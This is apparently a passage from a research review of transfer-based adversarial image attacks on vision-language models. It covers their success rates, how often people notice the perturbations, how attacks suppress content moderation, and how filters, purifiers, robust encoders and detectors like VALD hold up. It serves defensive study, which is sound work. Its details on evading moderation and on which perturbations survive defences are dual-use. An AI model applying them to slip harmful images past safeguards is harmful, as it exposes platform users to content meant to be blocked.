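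Participants missed the changes in 58% of the altered images, even though they were looking for them. They noticed the other 42%, so the changes are not invisible. Someone scrolling past a picture without warning would presumably notice fewer. The result may also depend on the picture's size on the screen, since enlarging it makes the noise easier to see.

A second study compared four attacks with a budget of 16. Ten participants each saw 40 altered images, ten from each attack. They were told that half were clean and had to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, 30% from M-Attack and 32% from M-Attack-V2. Because everyone had to pick exactly half the images, the four percentages must average 50%, so they compare how conspicuous the attacks are and are not detection rates. M-Attack's changes were less conspicuous than AnyAttack's,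 but its percentage would have been higher if the comparison had included only subtle attacks.

Multiplying an attack's success rate by the share of images in which people don't notice the change gives a rough estimate of how often it both succeeds and goes unnoticed, assuming that the chance of misleading the model doesn't depend on whether a person notices. For M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Astra, the estimate is 0.44 × 0.73 ≈ 32% of images with a budget of ε = 8 and 0.68 × 0.58 ≈ 39% with ε = 16. On Grok 4.7 the estimates are 71% and 58%, so the smaller budget would be the more serious threat there, which an evaluation that reports only ε = 16 can miss.

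### What a false description shows about harm

A high success rate on descriptions shows that the attacker can change what the model takes the picture to be, but not that the model will also answer specific questions or make decisions as the attacker wants.

Nie and colleagues asked six commercial models questions about 300 source images. Average accuracy fell from 61% on clean images to 29% with M-Attack and 16% with O-Attack, so the effect isn't limited to requests for a description. But any wrong answer lowered the score, whether or not it fitted the target image. The test therefore shows that the models got worse at answering questions about the source, not that their answers fitted the target. Some of the remaining correct answers may be guesses, for instance on yes-or-no questions.

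The content moderation test is closer to real harm. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had to decide whether pictures showed violence, illegal activity, or sexual or shocking content. O-Attack reduced the average detection rate from 76% to 9% on GPT-5.5 and from 66% to 1% on Claude Opus 4.8. In one case, a model described a violent picture as people walking near a wall. A person would still see the violence, so a platform that relied on such a model alone could show the picture to its users.

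Hiding something is evidently easier than replacing it with something specific. O-Attack made GPT-5.5 describe the target in only 64 to 70% of cases, but it removed almost 90% of the model's detections of unsafe content. The usual success rate may therefore understate the danger from an attacker who only wants a model to overlook something.

When an attacker needs the model to get exact details wrong, such as the amount on an invoice or the name on a document, a judge that ignores fine detail can't tell whether the attack worked. Wang and colleagues report that PRAF-Attack struggles when the target consists of dense text and the source has strong black-and-white patterns, and they show an example that failed on several models. If that difficulty is general, these attacks would be poorly suited to hiding written instructions in a picture, although they can still make the model misidentify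 the scene.

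## Do defences stop these images?

A defence can clean a picture before the model receives it, use an image encoder that is less sensitive to small changes, or look for signs of tampering. Researchers have tried all three against crop matching. Mild filters such as JPEG compression stop few of the altered images on most closed models. Heavier processing and comparisons between several versions of a picture work much better, but so far only against attackers who made no attempt to get around them.

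### What a filter removes

Smoothing replaces each pixel value with one computed from the values around it. An average filter gives all neighbours the same weight, a Gaussian filter gives closer ones more weight, and a median filter takes the middle value. Suppose the perturbation along one row of pixels alternates between +16 and −16. Averaging over three pixels shrinks every change to about 5. If the changes are +16 for ten pixels and then −16 for the next ten, the same filter weakens only the two pixels where the sign flips. Smoothing should therefore remove fine patterns and leave coarse ones.

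JPEG compression has a similar effect. It describes each 8 × 8 pixel block as a sum of wave patterns and stores the finest ones least accurately. A lower quality setting discards more of them.

Learned purification uses a neural network to rebuild the image. Comdefend, for example, compresses the image into a short code and then reconstructs it. The reconstruction should keep what ordinary photographs contain and lose the rest, possibly including coarse patterns that a simple filter would miss.

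Jia and colleagues tested these defences in their FOA-Attack paper, with a success threshold of 0.5. The first row of the table comes from a separate experiment on 100 images, so it is only roughly comparable with the other rows.

| Processing | M-Attack, GPT-4o | FOA-Attack, GPT-4o | M-Attack, Claude 3.5 | FOA-Attack, Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 81% | 10% | 16% |
| JPEG | 60% | 75% | 9% | 14% |
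| Gaussian filter | 57% | 72% | 2% | 3% |
| Median filter | 39% | 59% | 3% | 4% |
| Average filter | 38% | 59% | 2% | 5% |
| Comdefend | 35% | 61% | 2% | 6% |

On GPT-4o, JPEG and Gaussian smoothing lower FOA-Attack's success rate by less than 10 points, which could be chance if each rate comes from 100 images. The other three defences clearly help, but M-Attack still succeeds about half as often as it does without a defence, and FOA-Attack about three quarters as often.

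Few attacks succeeded on Claude 3.5 even without a defence, and smoothing stopped most of those. This is a little surprising, because success on Claude 3.5 depended on the surrogate with 32-pixel patches, which should favour coarse patterns, and coarse patterns should survive smoothing best. Perhaps most of the successful attacks on Claude only just passed the threshold, so even a slight weakening made them fail.

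JPEG compression weakens the attack on at least one model. On the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B, M-Attack succeeded with 13% of the compressed images, compared with 39% of uncompressed images in a larger test.

### The Comdefend discrepancy

The text of FOA-Attack says that M-Attack drops below 10% under Comdefend on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but its table gives 35% and 37%.

The table is probably right. It lists an average similarity of 0.35 for M-Attack on GPT-4o under Comdefend, close to the 0.37 under the median filter, where the success rate was 39%. Wherever the table has a success rate below 10% for a closed model, the average similarity is 0.12 or less. The same paragraph also gives FOA-Attack 55% on GPT-4.1 under Comdefend, where the table has 63%, and its figures for Qwen2.5-VL-7B are about half the table's. Jia and colleagues may have written the text from an earlier set of results.

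Under Comdefend, FOA-Attack stays at 61% and M-Attack at 35%. That 26-point lead is notable, compared with 8 points without any defence. If M-Attack had fallen below 10%, the lead would have been more than 51 points, and matching patches would seem to make a perturbation almost immune to this defence.

### Adding noise and removing it again

Zhao and colleagues tested JPEG at quality 75 and a purification method called DiffPure. DiffPure first adds random noise to the picture,

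x_t = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · z

where x is the altered image, z is the noise, and a_t shrinks as the number of noise steps t grows. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, then removes the noise step by step. The idea is that the noise drowns the perturbation, and the diffusion model restores only what it knows from ordinary pictures.

These are the success rates at the more lenient threshold of 0.3. The first row repeats the rates without a defence from earlier tests.

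| Processing | M-Attack, GPT-4o | M-Attack-V2, GPT-4o | M-Attack, Claude 3.7 | M-Attack-V2, Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 99% | 37% | 67% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 91% | 97% | 34% | 68% |
| DiffPure, t = 25 | 43% | 72% | 10% | 20% |
| DiffPure, t = 75 | 4% | 7% | 2% | 6% |

JPEG compression made no measurable difference on these two models. DiffPure with 75 steps stopped almost all the attacks, including on Gemini 2.5, where M-Attack-V2 fell to 8%. After DiffPure, GPT-4o's descriptions contained at least one of the target's keywords for 13% of M-Attack-V2's images, not far above the roughly 8% expected by coincidence.

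The amount of noise makes these results plausible. If t counts steps of the usual 1,000-step schedule, the noise typically changes a pixel value by about 12 at t = 25 and about 32 at t = 75. M-Attack changes a pixel value by about 8 on average, so the noise at 75 steps would be about four times as large as the perturbation.

That much noise also obscures fine detail in the source image. Zhao and colleagues describe the stronger setting as close to generating the image from scratch. They don't report how well the models describe unaltered images after DiffPure, so it is unknown how much the defence worsens those descriptions. The attack's low success rate doesn't measure this, because it shows only that the answer no longer resembles the target, not that it fits the source.

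### The same filters against newer attacks

In their paper on IAU-FOA, Jia and colleagues tested six defences against that attack and two earlier attacks. The attacks targeted six commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The table shows the attacks' average success rates on 100 image pairs per model, with a threshold of 0.5.

| Processing | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
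| None | 64% | 69% | 86% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 56% | 64% | 80% |
| 16 levels per colour | 51% | 61% | 78% |
| Total-variation minimisation | 50% | 57% | 74% |
| Median filter, 3 × 3 pixels | 34% | 38% | 61% |
| Comdefend | 37% | 39% | 62% |
| DISCO | 30% | 38% | 59% |

Total-variation minimisation replaces the image with a similar one that has less variation between neighbouring pixels. DISCO is a learned purifier that predicts each pixel from its surroundings.

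Reducing the number of colour levels is poorly suited to removing small changes, because rounding makes the perturbation coarser without reducing its average effect over a larger area. Sixteen levels between 0 and 255 are 17 apart. A change of 8 pushes roughly half of all values across a rounding boundary, and each of those then moves by 17.

The median filter did about as well as the two learned purifiers, although it needs no training and hardly any computing time. On this evidence, learned purification of this kind offers little extra protection. The learned purifiers may preserve the picture better, which would be a good reason to prefer them, but Jia and colleagues report no results for clean images.

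IAU-FOA kept about 70% of its success rate under the three strongest defences, while the other two attacks kept about half. The brightness and colour changes in its search may have made it less sensitive to processing in general. Stronger attacks also lose fewer successes because their similarity scores start higher, even if a filter weakens every attack equally. For example, if a filter lowers every score by 0.1, an image that scored 0.8 still counts as a success at a threshold of 0.5, but one that scored 0.55 doesn't.

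### Why would training on crops help against filters?

The search enlarges a crop in every round, which averages neighbouring pixels much as a mild smoothing filter does. Patterns that alternate from pixel to pixel partly cancel out, so the search gains little from them. Coarser patterns survive the enlargement and should also survive blur and JPEG compression, even though the search never includes either. The regularisation from cropping, discussed earlier, should also help, because a pattern that works in many alignments can't depend on the exact value of any one pixel.

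The natural comparison is with attacks that match whole images, such as AttackVLM. Zhao and colleagues tested AttackVLM against JPEG and DiffPure, but in their experiments it almost never succeeds on closed models even without a defence, so the tests can't show how much a filter weakens it. Jia and colleagues found it more successful on some closed models but didn't test it against their filters. Both kinds of attack work on open models, and *VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) comes closest to such a comparison, using LLaVA. It tests M-Attack and MF-ii, the image-to-image version of AttackVLM, against a defence that has the model describe ten processed versions of a picture and then merges the descriptions. The score is the similarity between the final description and a correct one. Clean images scored 0.72, while attacked images without a defence scored 0.27 for MF-ii and 0.36 for M-Attack.

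| Processing of the ten versions | MF-ii | M-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Crops 95% as wide and high as the image | 0.716 | 0.359 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 0.712 | 0.653 |
| Gaussian blur, strongest setting | 0.718 | 0.707 |
| Random masking of 10% of the pixels | 0.694 | 0.687 |

Cropping defeats MF-ii completely but has no effect on M-Attack, as expected, since M-Attack trains on crops. M-Attack also keeps slightly more of its effect than MF-ii does under mild compression. Strong blur and masking remove nearly all of both attacks' effect.

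So training on crops seems to protect a perturbation fully against cropping but only slightly against filters. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the crops, because M-Attack also uses different surrogates and MF-ii has access to the victim's own encoder. A cleaner experiment would compute perturbations with the same surrogates and budget, with and without source crops, and measure how much of its effect each perturbation keeps after the same filter. A third version could shift the crops without enlarging them, to test whether the averaging is what helps.

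### Encoders trained on altered images

Adversarial training tries to remove the weakness itself. In each training step, it computes a perturbation that disturbs the encoder as much as possible, then adjusts the encoder to resist it. FARE, a widely used version for CLIP, minimises

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖ f(x + δ) − f₀(x) ‖²

where f₀ is the original encoder and f the new one. The new encoder learns to give an altered image the embedding that the original gave the clean one, so a language model built for CLIP can use it without retraining.

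Kadvil and colleagues put a FARE encoder into LLaVA. Its training had covered perturbations up to a budget of 4.

| Image | LLaVA with ordinary CLIP | LLaVA with FARE | Ordinary CLIP with VALD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.722 | 0.672 | 0.723 |
| M-Attack, ε = 8 | 0.429 | 0.671 | 0.702 |
| M-Attack, ε = 16 | 0.360 | 0.517 | 0.673 |

M-Attack had no measurable effect on the robust encoder at a budget of 8. At 16, it did considerable damage, though less than on ordinary CLIP. The robust encoder also made descriptions of clean pictures somewhat worse, and that drawback applies to every image a user sends.

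Results are similar for other robust encoders against other attacks. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) finds that LLaVA with ordinary CLIP fails almost completely under strong attacks with a budget of 8. Its encoder, DAFT, scores 1.4 points higher than FARE on questions about images. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adversarially trained encoders also resist SSA-CWA with a budget of 16. That attack used five surrogates but only 50 rounds, and any wrong answer counted as a success, so the result is weak evidence about crop matching.

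The defence may look stronger than it is because all of M-Attack's surrogates are ordinary encoders. *VEAttack* finds that perturbations computed on ordinary CLIP transfer poorly to robust encoders, but that those computed on FARE, a robust encoder, lowered the performance of models with ordinary CLIP by 58.5% on average. An attacker who expects a robust encoder could use robust surrogates, but nobody has yet reported how well crop matching works with them.

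### Comparing views of the same picture

A clean photograph of a dog still shows a dog after slight blurring. If an altered picture gives different answers before and after, something is probably wrong with it. VALD builds a detector on this idea. It makes K = 10 versions of the picture by cropping, masking, blurring and compressing it, and computes

(1/K) · Σ_k sim( z(x), z(T_k(x)) )

where z is the encoder's output and T_k(x) is the k-th version. An average below a fixed threshold makes the picture suspicious. Kadvil and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of clean pictures fall below it.

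The model then describes a suspicious picture and its ten versions. If the descriptions also disagree, a language model merges them, keeping what most of them share and dropping what appears only once or twice.

VALD's detector caught 99.5% of M-Attack's images on LLaVA, 99.7% on MiniGPT-v2 and 95.5% on Qwen3-VL. It also flagged between 4% and 7% of clean images. If 50 of 1,000 pictures were altered, a 4% false alarm rate would flag 38 clean pictures along with the 50 altered ones, so more than two in five alarms would be false. In VALD a false alarm only causes a delay, because the merged description of a clean picture is about as good as the direct one, but a service that blocked every flagged picture would annoy many users.

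Most clean pictures pass the first check and take 1.9 seconds, compared with 1.8 without a defence. A picture that goes through every stage takes 23 seconds. When 95% of pictures are clean, the average is 3.8 seconds, about twice as long as without a defence.

The merged descriptions of M-Attack's images scored 0.67 on LLaVA, slightly below the 0.72 for clean images. The crops probably lower the score, since using only ten blurred versions gave 0.707. SmoothVLM, an older defence that only masks random pixels, scored 0.667 on the same images, so VALD's advantage here is mainly speed.

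A detector may also fail because it shares the attacked model's weakness. MirrorCheck, for example, generates an image from the model's description of the input picture and compares the two images' embeddings. If crop matching has moved the altered picture's embedding close to the target's, and the model describes the target, the two embeddings may match closely. To detect the attack, MirrorCheck would need an encoder that the perturbation doesn't affect.

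*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) instead presents SAEgis, a detector that examines the model's internal vectors. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks these vectors down into a small number of active features. The paper tests SAEgis on M-Attack and FOA-Attack, which are more recent than the attacks used to test many earlier detectors. It reports that SAEgis also works across different kinds of images and attacks.

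### Noticing the noise is not enough

Zhao and colleagues found that o3 sometimes pointed out suspicious artefacts in M-Attack-V2's images but still gave a final answer that followed the target. It answered without visible reasoning, reasoned briefly, or zoomed in on an unclear area, as in the earlier example. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often each type of response occurred.

*V-Attack* (2025) similarly reports that when the noise was obvious, GPT-4o sometimes added that it suspected the image was AI-generated, but the attack still succeeded.

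A model's warning that an image may have been manipulated could help if the system acted on it, for instance by refusing to answer or running a slower check. Bing Chat's refusals stopped some altered images in 2023. The usual success rate doesn't account for such warnings, because the judge compares only the content of the two descriptions. A person who reads the warning before a false description is less likely to believe the description, but a program that extracts only the description will miss the warning.

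### Attackers who know the defence

None of the tests on M-Attack and its successors described here reports an attacker who adapted to the defence. The images were finished before anyone filtered or checked them, so the results show how a defence performs against an attacker who doesn't expect it. Attackers would soon expect a defence that many services adopted.

Kadvil and colleagues argue that mixing several kinds of processing protects VALD against attacks that target only one of them. They cite M-Attack as an example because it trains on crops. But M-Attack made the crop views useless even though it wasn't designed to defeat VALD. An attack designed against the whole mix would be a much harder test.

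Two papers on other attacks each test a defence against attackers who know about it. *ATAC* (2025) gives the attacker full knowledge of the processing steps and settings of its defence for CLIP. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, test a detector that compares an image with a collection of general text prompts and looks for unusual patterns in the similarities.

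*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) sets out a particularly strict procedure for testing diffusion-based purifiers. The attack takes the purifier into account for 60 rounds, and the researchers extend it to 180 to check that it had not stopped too early. They also verify that the model's accuracy doesn't rise when the attacker is allowed to change the picture more. Allowing larger changes can't weaken the best possible attack, so a rise would mean the attack had failed to find the defence's weaknesses.
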